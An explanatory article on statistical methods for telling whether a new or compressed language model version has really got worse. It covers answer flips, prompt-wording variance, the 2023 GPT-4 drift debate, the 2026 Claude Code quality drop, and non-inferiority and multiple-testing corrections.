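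Under this rule, the 8B copy with 8-bit weights also counts as significantly worse, although its pooled p-value is 0.21. Its other two p-values are about 0.013, mainly because of GPQA, where the copy lost 17 items and gained 4. On the other five tests together, it lost 560 and gained 545. The GPQA result could be real damage to one skill or one of the false alarms the rule allows.

### Can the test detect a loss of 0.3 points?

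The paper's abstract states that the tests can confidently attribute a 0.3% loss to real degradation. This claim is based on the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, which lost 453 correct answers and gained 395. The p-value is 0.025 for the pooled test, 0.046 for the max-drop test and 0.076 for Fisher's method.

This evidence is weak, given that it comes from one of many comparisons. The main experiments include 17 comparisons with an original model. Six show very strong evidence of a loss, with pooled p-values of 0.00002 or less. One of the six, a 4-bit copy of the 70B model, lost 39 points, apparently because of a software bug. The rule flags two of the other eleven (this one and the 8B copy with 8-bit weights). Even if none of the eleven had really got worse, the rule would flag two or more of them 10% to 50% of the time, depending on whether its false alarm rate is closer to 5% or 15%. This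 calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although many share the same original.

There are other reasons to suspect a real loss. The same change clearly damaged the 8B model, and the 70B model's loss is almost entirely in MMLU-Pro, one of the three tests on which the 8B model got worse. On the other four tests, the 70B model lost 143 items and gained 141. But according to the power formula, a true loss of 0.3 points on this test set would give a significant pooled result only about two thirds of the time, and the smallest loss detectable with 80% power is about 0.36 points. The much stronger results for losses of 0.6 and 0.8 points are better evidence of what the method can detect.

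### When a loss is small enough to accept

To show that a copy is good enough, the tester needs a confidence interval that lies wholly within an acceptable margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses a 90% interval and works out how many items this takes. If the true difference is zero, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = 6.18 × f/m²

where f is the flip rate and m is the margin. On the general knowledge exam MMLU, a typical compressed model flips 14% of items, so a margin of 2 points takes 2,164 items and a margin of 1 point takes four times as many. GPQA is harder for most models but needs only 749 items for the 2-point margin, because compression typically flips fewer than 5% of its items.

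For Kübler and colleagues' FP8 copy, the 90% interval runs from a loss of 0.26 points to a gain of 0.35, so the copy would pass with a margin of half a point. For the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, the interval covers losses between 0.05 and 0.52 points. A company that could tolerate a loss of one point could use that copy without knowing whether the loss is real.

Two models can have equal scores even when many answers flip. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median flip rate was about five times the median difference in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. The paper also compared two methods of 4-bit compression, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a random sample of text to adjust the compressed weights. Drawing another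 sample changed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons.

### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

An upgrade replaces the weights with newly trained ones, so it can change many more answers than compression does. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions about physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. Llama's score rose from 37.0% to 38.6% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 47.7%.

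To decide which items had changed, Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than the error of the measurement:

RCI = (p₂ − p₁)/S, where S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²) and SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the old and new versions' answers to an item that were right, and SD is the standard deviation of these shares across items. The reliability r measures how consistent the ranking of items by difficulty is across repeated answers. Cacioli estimated it by splitting the ten answers to each item into two sets of five, correlating the item scores from the two sets, and adjusting the result for the full ten answers. An item has changed reliably if its RCI is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

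Cacioli excluded 1,048 items for Llama, mostly ones that both versions always or never answered correctly. Llama became reliably better on 321 (34%) of the remaining 952 items and reliably worse on 270 (28%). Qwen improved on 306 of 652 items and got worse on 254. The small gains in the average were therefore the net result of much larger changes in both directions.

However, the method overcounts changes. For Llama, S is 0.085, so a change of two answers out of ten is enough to count as reliable. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, their results will differ by at least two answers half the time. With a 90% chance, this still happens about a quarter of the time. The false alarm rate is far above the intended 5% because the formula uses the same S for every item. Items that a model nearly always or nearly never solves have little answer noise and lower S, making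 it too small for the rest.

To find out how many changes chance could explain, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times. 95% of the shuffles produced at most 229 changes in each direction for Llama and 299 for Qwen. By this standard, both of Llama's counts exceed chance, but Qwen's 254 losses do not.

These limits appear to test only whether gains outnumber losses. They match what would happen if each shuffle swapped all ten of one version's answers to an item with all ten of the other's, which turns a gain into a loss but never removes a change. Qwen had 560 changes, and if a coin toss decided whether each was a gain or a loss, there would be about 299 or fewer gains 95% of the time. Llama's limit fits 426 changes, a lower total that the paper also reports and that a threshold of three answers would produce.

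Cacioli's reliability figures give a rough estimate of how many apparent changes are due to chance. If no item had changed, noise in the answers would still push about 200 to 300 of the 2,000 Llama items over the two-answer threshold, compared with the 591 observed. For Qwen, whose answers were more consistent, noise would push about 100 over, compared with 560 observed. Both upgrades therefore changed many items in each direction, but up to half of Llama's apparent changes could be noise.

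Chance also partly determines which items changed. An item that the old version happened to get wrong all ten times can only improve, and one that it got right every time can only get worse, which helps explain why low-scoring items mostly improved and high-scoring items mostly declined. This effect does not explain why Llama 3.1 got worse mainly in physics and Qwen 3 mainly in law.

### The same pattern with 50 answers per item

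Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, dealt with the noise by collecting 50 answers to each of 900 items from each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant after a correction for the number of items. To check the method, they pooled the 100 answers that two versions gave to an item and split them at random into two sets of 50, so any difference between the sets was due to chance. In at least 95% of 1,000 such shuffles, no item counted as changed.

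In the real data, 12% to 24% of items changed, depending on the test and the pair of versions. Every comparison included both gains and losses. On a set of hard olympiad problems, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, doing reliably better on 17% of items and reliably worse on 6%. These shares would be lower on many other tests, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

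Some of the losses concern only the format of the answer. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading. When the grader ignored small formatting differences, the gap was 0.04 points. The format errors could still break software that reads the answers automatically.

Xu and Wu also compared these results with those from a single answer per version. Across all nine comparisons, 175 items flipped from right to wrong in the single answers, but only 87 of these had reliably become worse. Another 8 had reliably improved, and the rest showed either no important change or no clear result. In total, 202 items had reliably become worse, so the single answers missed 115 of them. A list of flips from one run of each version is therefore a poor guide to which items need attention, even when the total count gives a sound test of the average.

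### Predicting which items will get worse

A company could skip most of this testing if it could predict which answers an upgrade was likely to make worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would predict this in five upgrades of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and in a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as an extreme case. They used six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

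New errors were common even when a model clearly improved. From Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 8.2 points, but the new version got wrong 274 of the 999 items that the old one had answered correctly. Some of those 274 earlier correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple choice and the models answered without reasoning first.

On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence in its answer was the best predictor of spoiled answers. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a spoiled answer as riskier than a preserved one, was 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro items that the old version had answered correctly. The AUC fell to about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing, when Sheng and Lu included the items that the old version had got wrong, as a company without an answer key would have to. On harder mathematics and programming, measures of how much the two versions'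 token probabilities differed often added information, but the best measure varied from one upgrade to the next, and combining several rarely helped.

The old version's confidence predicted losses fairly well on MMLU-Pro but hardly at all on the programming test HumanEval. This suggests that Kübler and colleagues' shortcut of dropping items with stable answers may be less safe for upgrades than for compression. Sheng and Lu used only one answer per version, so some of the losses were probably noise that no signal could have predicted.

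*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) shows that the prompt also affects how many judgements get worse after an upgrade. The paper tested models that judge whether a search result is relevant. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 made 4.8% of judgements worse with a simple prompt and 11.5% with a detailed rubric.

Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. For Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, choosing requests by the new version's confidence recovered 40% of the spoiled answers. But the old version also fails on some returned requests that the new one would have answered correctly. They tried a signal based on comparing the two versions in three cases, and overall accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 tasks.

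## GPT-4 in March and June 2023: a difference that depended on the questions and the prompt

The Llama, Qwen and GPT-5 upgrades changed many answers in both directions, and the averages mostly moved by a few points. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported a far larger change in GPT-4, almost all of it in one direction. It compared the March and June 2023 versions on 500 questions such as whether 17077 is a prime number. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. GPT-3.5, the other model behind ChatGPT, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%.

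Many users had complained for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and they took the paper as confirmation.

Chance cannot explain the result. With 500 items, each GPT-4 score has a standard error of 0.7 points, and the unpaired difference between them has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 95-point gap is nearly 100 standard errors from zero. The coin-toss test leads to the same conclusion. Even if every question flipped, 488 would have gone from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, and a fair coin would produce a split that lopsided less than once in 10¹²⁰ attempts. The two versions responded differently to these 500 questions, but that doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at recognizing primes.

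### Five hundred questions with one right answer

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that calls every number prime would score 100% and one that calls every number composite would score zero, though neither can tell primes from composites.

They therefore tried 500 composite numbers from the same range, roughly 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes, and they left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not use shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime as well, and the June version called almost all of them composite. This suggests that both versions were mostly guessing and differed only in which answer they guessed.

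The March version's explanations looked like calculations. For 19997, it listed the primes up to 139 that might divide the number, then stated that none did, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that doing the check is hard to distinguish from only appearing to do it, since a model could test each candidate without printing the remainders.

If a model gives the same reply to every number, the 500 primes form one cluster and provide about as much information as one question. Using 50,000 primes would have cut the calculated standard error to a tenth but not corrected the mistake, because the error bar was for the success rate on primes and the claim was about the ability to tell primes from other numbers.

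Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test and revised their figures to 84% for March and 51% for June. If the results on the primes stayed the same, these averages imply that the March version got about 70% of the composites right and the June version nearly all of them. The June version still looks like a model that answers "composite" to everything, but the March version did better than guessing.

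The choice of composites probably explains why Narayanan and Kapoor found no such skill. More than half of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even, and only about 5% have no factor below 30. An ordinary sample of composites is therefore much easier than theirs. If the 70% and the near-100% apply to ordinary composites, the comparison depends on the mix of numbers as follows:

| Share of primes in the test | March version | June version |
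|---|---|---|
| 100% (the original test) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% (the revised test) | 84% | 51% |
| 11% (numbers drawn at random from the range) | about 73% | about 89% |

The June version would have scored higher on randomly drawn numbers because most numbers are composite. All three comparisons would be statistically significant with 500 items. To measure the skill itself, a tester has to report success rates on primes and composites separately.

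### Reasoning and formatting that changed between versions

Both versions were prompted to think step by step. The March version's replies averaged 821 characters and the June version's fewer than 4, about the length of "No". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this but thought it mattered little for primes, because the long replies did not include the divisions needed to test a number either.

On another task the missing steps mattered a great deal. A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues asked the models to count happy numbers, with and without the request to reason:

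| GPT-4 version | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The June version scored 5 points better than the March version without the request but 48 points worse with it. With the request, its answer was usually that there was only one happy number. The June version may still have been able to work through the problem, but this prompt no longer got it to do so.

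The programming test had a different fault. Chen and colleagues took 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, asked for "the code only", and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to wrap its programs in triple quotation marks, which format code in chat windows but stop the program from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March version still scored 52% and the June version scored 70%. The rise from 26 problems to 35 is 1.9 standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent, which is weak evidence that the June version programmed better but good evidence against a large decline.

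Formatting also made GPT-4 appear to improve greatly. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts from Wikipedia, the score of an agent built on GPT-4 rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the agent's software could not read its reply because the format was wrong. In a milder case that Xu and Wu found in 2026, the IFBench loss nearly disappeared when the grader ignored small formatting differences.

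### A change in behavior or a loss of ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behavior. In their account, a model gains its capabilities in pre-training, the first stage of training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper, developers do it regularly, and it largely determines how the model responds to a given prompt. The distinction is less clear now that developers use reinforcement learning after pre-training to improve mathematics and programming, but it still matters for interpreting a test. One failed prompt shows only that the model failed with that prompt. To argue that the model has lost an ability, a tester would have to try other reasonable prompts and accept right answers in any form.

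By this standard, Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the paper gave no evidence of lost capability. But their reply doesn't prove that every capability survived, and the happy-number results leave some doubt.

Chen and colleagues were right that the services had changed a great deal in three months with little explanation. For some tests, they also compared the change with the variation between runs of the same version. On opinion-poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June, while two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of these questions in March but only 22.1% in June, often replying instead that it had no personal opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such shifts can break a customer's product just as a loss of ability would.

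### Adding the wording to the error bar

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, call the underlying mistake the fixed-effect fallacy, a term from research on language. An experimenter commits it by testing particular words or sentences and then making a claim about all words or sentences, as if the choice could not matter. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach", using 500 new lists for each condition. It answered correctly 48% of the time when the question came before the list, and 76% when the list came first. With the original wording but "airedale" and "aspidistra" in place of the fruits, it scored 30%.

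The usual 95% interval for each of these scores is about plus or minus 4 points. That is fine for one wording and one pair of words, but the uncertainty about GPT-4's ability to count is at least that large.

A tester can treat wordings the way earlier formulas treat items, as a sample from all the wordings that someone might reasonably have used. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, does this with a mixed-effects model. In a simplified form, it adds two terms to the equation for comparing several versions:

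score = overall average + version effect + item effect + wording effect + version-by-wording effect + remaining noise

The wording effect raises or lowers both versions' scores equally, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The difference still includes the version-by-wording effect, which is how much more a wording raises one version's score than the other's. A comparison under one wording therefore measures the sum of the version effect and the version-by-wording effect, and no amount of data from that wording can separate them.

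Suppose the true difference between two versions varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of τ. If the tester asks N items in each of V wordings, once per version, the standard error of the average difference is

SE(A − B) = √(τ²/V + ω²/N + σ²/(N × V))

As before, ω² is the question noise left after pairing. Here σ² is the combined answer noise of the two versions, plus any variation in how a wording affects individual items. Using more wordings is the only way to shrink the first term.

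As an invented example, suppose τ is 3 points, ω² is 0.04 and σ² is 0.12. With 1,000 items and one wording, the usual paired standard error is then 1.3 points, the same value Wang's rule gives for two versions with 80% accuracy. The table compares four ways to run the test, with standard errors in points.

| Items | Wordings | Answers per version | Error for these wordings only | Error for wordings in general |
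|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 10, each item in one of them | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 10, each item in all of them | 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

A 4-point gain on 1,000 items with one prompt wording is 3.2 standard errors from zero by the usual calculation, but only 1.2 when the standard error includes the choice of wording. Using ten times as many items barely reduces this larger error. Dividing the same 1,000 items among ten wordings halves it without requiring more answers, provided that both versions get each item in the same wording.

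The tester has to estimate τ from the spread of the differences across wordings, after subtracting the noise in each difference. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks (2026)* warns that studies with one answer per prompt mistake answer noise for an effect of the prompt. A handful of wordings gives only a rough estimate of τ. If the tester estimates the standard error only from the spread of five differences, the 95% interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

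Messing requires all the wordings to pose the same task, with the same answer format and amount of reasoning, so the two happy-number prompts would count as separate tests. On MMLU, accuracy under four acceptable wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall estimate. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the longer replies. If Messing had included the fifth and marked the cut-off replies wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

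More data can make an interval less likely to contain the value it is meant to estimate. Messing used AI judges to score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The target was the average over three judges and five wordings of the judge's instructions. With 100 matches, intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

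For agents, the scaffold plays the role of prompt wording because it sets the instructions and tools. Messing analyzed 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and estimated that the model-by-scaffold effect has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. That effect alone produces an error of about 5 points in the difference between two models under one scaffold. The leaderboard's run-to-run intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, while Messing's intervals overlap for all 16.

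### How far rewording moves scores

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, on 53 tasks. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the best and worst format was 6.4 points on the median task and 56 points on the most sensitive one. For Llama 2 70B, the median gap was 17 points. These gaps are between the extremes of up to 320 formats, so they are much larger than the typical effect of switching from one format to another.

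Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of this sensitivity on the grading. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when software graded answers by the probabilities the model gave to the options. When a second model judged the full reply instead, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point.

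Rankings also became more consistent across templates. A rank correlation of 1 means two templates put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when the model graded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so better grading only partly solves the problem. On MATH, where the ordinary grading program already recognized equivalent answers, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

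When a model grades the answers, the wording of its own prompt can also change the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports rankings of four models under five paraphrases of the grader's instructions. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, 43% of the models' positions changed between paraphrases, and one model ranked anywhere from first to last.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made harmless changes to the questions in eight tests, including typos, stray spaces and quotation marks, added context and paraphrases. Average scores fell by as much as 21%. Paraphrasing usually lowered scores only slightly. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered the six open models' scores by at most 1.2 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4, though GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost 5.7. Typos and other changes to words lowered every model's score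 by between 6 and 10 points in the worst case.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even between two models that were nearly tied. Romanou and colleagues also attribute up to half of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers to the prompt changes. They treat this share as an upper limit because each model answered only once per variant.

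Other studies found steadier rankings or smaller effects. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their order. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) averaged scores over eight runs for each of a set of prompts that differed in wording, detail and layout. Across three models and four benchmarks, the standard deviation between these averages was mostly below 1 point and at most 1.9. On a benchmark with as few questions as GPQA Diamond, answer noise alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 1 point, so it may account entirely for some of these figures.

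Few of these studies measure whether a change of prompt affects the old and new versions differently, which matters most for comparing versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* measures this for models that judge search results. With the simple prompt, upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with human judges from 55.8% to 35.6%. With the detailed rubric, agreement on the same documents rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. The two prompts set up the task quite differently, so this is a larger change than a paraphrase. But a team that tried only one of them could have concluded that the upgrade made the model much worse or clearly better, depending on which prompt it used.

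### When one prompt is enough

A company whose product always sends the same instructions doesn't need to generalize to other wordings. The τ term then drops out, just as question noise does for a fixed suite of tasks, and the smaller errors in the table apply. Averaging over wordings the product never uses could hide a failure that every customer will see.

The right comparison depends on whether the company will rewrite its prompt for the new model. If it won't, it should test both versions with the existing prompt. Engineers may have spent months adjusting that prompt to the old version, which puts the new one at a disadvantage, but customers would experience the same disadvantage after the switch. If the company will rewrite the prompt, it should follow *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi and colleagues, 2024), which recommends comparing models for a particular product by each one's best prompt,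 and measuring robustness by the average over many prompts. The final comparison then needs test items that weren't used to choose the prompts.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio adapts its prompts to a new model. Its engineers run a fixed set of tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then run separate regression tests to check that the existing workload still works. The first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure reduced that to a couple of weeks.

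Such a suite can catch only the failures its makers thought to check for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested the same prompts across updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance was almost twice as likely to drop sharply on requirements the prompt left out as on those it stated. The August version of GPT-4o, for example, was on average 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

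## Claude Code in spring 2026: a drop the tests missed

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make it less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Engineers later removed individual lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of tests. On one of those tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the line included, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

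Anthropic did not publish error bars or the size of any test. It also did not say whether the 3% drop was in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. A relative drop of 3% from a score of 80% would be 2.4 points.

Users had been complaining since early March, so the new line can't explain most of their complaints. Anthropic traced the earlier ones to two other changes. From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code's default reasoning effort was lower. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the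 company's response.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Session files hold far more detail than complaints do, but the tasks that users give an agent also change over time. A test suite avoids this problem by giving both versions the same tasks.

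### How large a test has to be to show a 3-point drop

The sample-size formula and Wang's rule of thumb show how easily a test can miss a drop of this size. The table assumes that the old prompt scores 80% and that the agent answers each item once with each prompt.

| Items | Standard error of the difference | Power for a 3-point drop | Power for a 2.4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 points | 22% | 16% |
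| 500 | 1.8 points | 39% | 27% |
| 1,400 | 1.1 points | 80% | 61% |
| 2,200 | 0.9 points | 94% | 80% |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so one run of each version would miss a true 3-point drop about 61% of the time. A tester who looks only for drops can use a one-sided threshold, which raises the power from 39% to 51%.

Running each task several times would probably help more. The two versions of Claude Code had the same weights and differed by one line of instructions, so mostly the same tasks should be hard for both. If their paired question noise were as small as Wang measured between two checkpoints, four answers per task from each version would raise the power on 500 tasks to about 87%.

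InfoQ attributes the missed drop to a test suite that was too narrow. That is plausible, since the drop appeared only in a broader set, but the original suite may also have been too small. Adding more items of the same kind would not have revealed the drop if the suite had no tasks that the length limit harmed. If it had some, but too few, the drop could have appeared in the results and been mistaken for noise.

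Pooling the flips from several tests, as Kübler and colleagues do, could also hide such a drop. If a change lowers the score by 3 points on one of ten equally long tests and doesn't affect the others, the pooled score falls by only 0.3 points. With 500 items in each test, the pooled comparison would detect the drop about 8% of the time.

### Why "no regressions" is weak evidence

Suppose the old prompt scores 80.0% on 500 items and the new one 79.6%. The p-value is 0.8, so a tester would report no significant regression. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 3.1, so the result is consistent with a 3-point drop. Tests with fewer items find even fewer significant regressions, so a company that releases every change that shows no significant regression has an incentive to test badly.

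Non-inferiority testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is unacceptably worse, and requires the data to rule this out. The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the largest loss that would be tolerable. If d is the true score of the new version minus that of the old one, the two hypotheses, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets them out, are

H₀: d ≤ −Δ and H₁: d > −Δ

The new version passes if the lower confidence bound for d, the observed difference minus 1.645 standard errors, is above −Δ. This gives a 5% risk of passing a version whose loss equals the margin Δ.

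Suppose the margin in the example is 2 points. With 500 items, the lower bound is −0.4 − 1.645 × 1.8, or about −3.3 points, so the new prompt fails. With the same 0.4-point loss on 4,000 items, the standard error would be 0.63 points and the lower bound −1.4 points, so the prompt would pass.

The earlier formula for checking compressed models, n = 6.18 × f/m², also gives the number of items a non-inferiority test needs. At 80% accuracy, Wang's rule implies a flip rate f of 16%, so with a 2-point margin m, the test needs about 2,470 items to have an 80% chance of passing if the two prompts are equally good. If the new prompt is actually half a point worse, the test needs about 4,400 items, because it has to distinguish a loss of 0.5 points from a loss of 2.

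*Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses this formula for an equivalence test, which also has to rule out a gain larger than the margin. With the sample size the formula gives, the chance of passing this stricter test is only about 60%, because the interval can extend too far on either side. Raising the chance to 80% requires replacing 6.18 in the formula with 8.56, which increases the paper's 2,164 MMLU items for a 2-point margin to about 3,000.

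### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how the product is used. Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019), written for people who run website experiments, cites clinical-trial guidance that sets the margin at the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A version can pass and still be statistically significantly worse. For example, an interval from a 1.6-point loss to a 0.2-point loss excludes zero but stays within a 2-point margin. A company that would not accept this result needs a smaller margin.

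The test is nearly meaningless if the margin is too wide. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tested an intervention on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with 600 grade-school mathematics problems and a margin of 5 points. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.9, so the intervention passed. But the model's accuracy was about 12%, so it could have lost two fifths of its correct answers and stayed within the margin. Another model in the experiment scored 2.3% and could not have lost 5 points, so the paper does not treat its result as evidence of quality.

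A test with a 5-point margin would also have missed the Claude Code drop. *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a comparison by researchers at Shandong University of three harnesses (scaffolds) on nearly 500 programming tasks. The most elaborate and the simplest were equivalent within 5 points. This is good evidence against a large difference between them, but they could still differ by 3 points.

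Testers also have to set the margin before they see the scores. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared compressed models on 542 programming tasks and chose its 3-point margin afterwards. It discloses this and reports that its verdicts stay the same for margins from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a narrow range. After a correction for testing several model sizes, the p-values for non-inferiority were 0.051, below 0.001 and 0.051, so two of the three narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold.

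*Steering Under Compression* (2026) fixed its 3-point margin in advance. It called a compressed model "equivalent" if the whole 90% interval lay within the margin, "meaningfully worse" if the whole interval showed a loss larger than the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise. By these rules, the invented 500-item comparison is inconclusive, which is a much better description than "no regressions". Few developers commit to a margin in advance, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* found that none of the 16 equivalence claims it audited had done so.

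### Searching through many tests and many prompt lines

Anthropic has promised to run a broad suite of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep measuring the effect of each line. This will catch more real drops but also produce more false alarms.

Suppose a team removes 20 lines one at a time and runs ten tests for each, with 500 items per test and 80% accuracy. If no line has any effect, each of the 200 comparisons has a 4.7% chance of making the line appear to lower accuracy by at least 3 points, so the team should expect about nine such results. For one harmless line, the worst of the ten tests will show an apparent drop of 2.8 points on average.

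The drop appeared in two models, which makes the evidence against the length limit stronger than a drop in one model would. If the two models' noise is independent, a harmless line has a 0.2% chance of showing a drop of at least 3 points in both models on a given test. Across 200 combinations of line and test, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about one in three. With 1,400 items per test, that chance falls to about one in 800. The strength of Anthropic's evidence therefore depends heavily on the number of items, lines and tests, none of which it published.

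Removing the line was reasonable even on weak evidence, since the only downside was longer replies. The 3% figure is less certain. InfoQ treats one user's workaround as further confirmation that the length limit did harm, but the workaround targeted five problems at once, so its success can't show which of them mattered.

Two standard corrections deal with long lists of results. Both begin by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. In Holm's method, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes it, the tester compares the i-th of m p-values with 0.05/(m − i + 1), stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold, and counts only the earlier ones as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method uses a threshold of 0.05 × i/m. The tester finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant. The table applies both methods to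 six invented p-values.

| Test | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.0083 | yes | 0.0083 | yes |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0100 | yes | 0.0167 | yes |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0125 | no | 0.0250 | yes |
| D | 0.040 | 0.0167 | no | 0.0333 | no |
| E | 0.200 | 0.0250 | no | 0.0417 | no |
| F | 0.600 | 0.0500 | no | 0.0500 | no |

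Without a correction, four of the six results would count as significant. Holm's method leaves two and Benjamini–Hochberg three.

Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the tester can compare directly with 0.05. For Benjamini–Hochberg, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the formula

q₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × m/j for any j from i to m

For test C, this is 0.020 × 6/3 = 0.040, and for test D it is 0.040 × 6/4 = 0.060.

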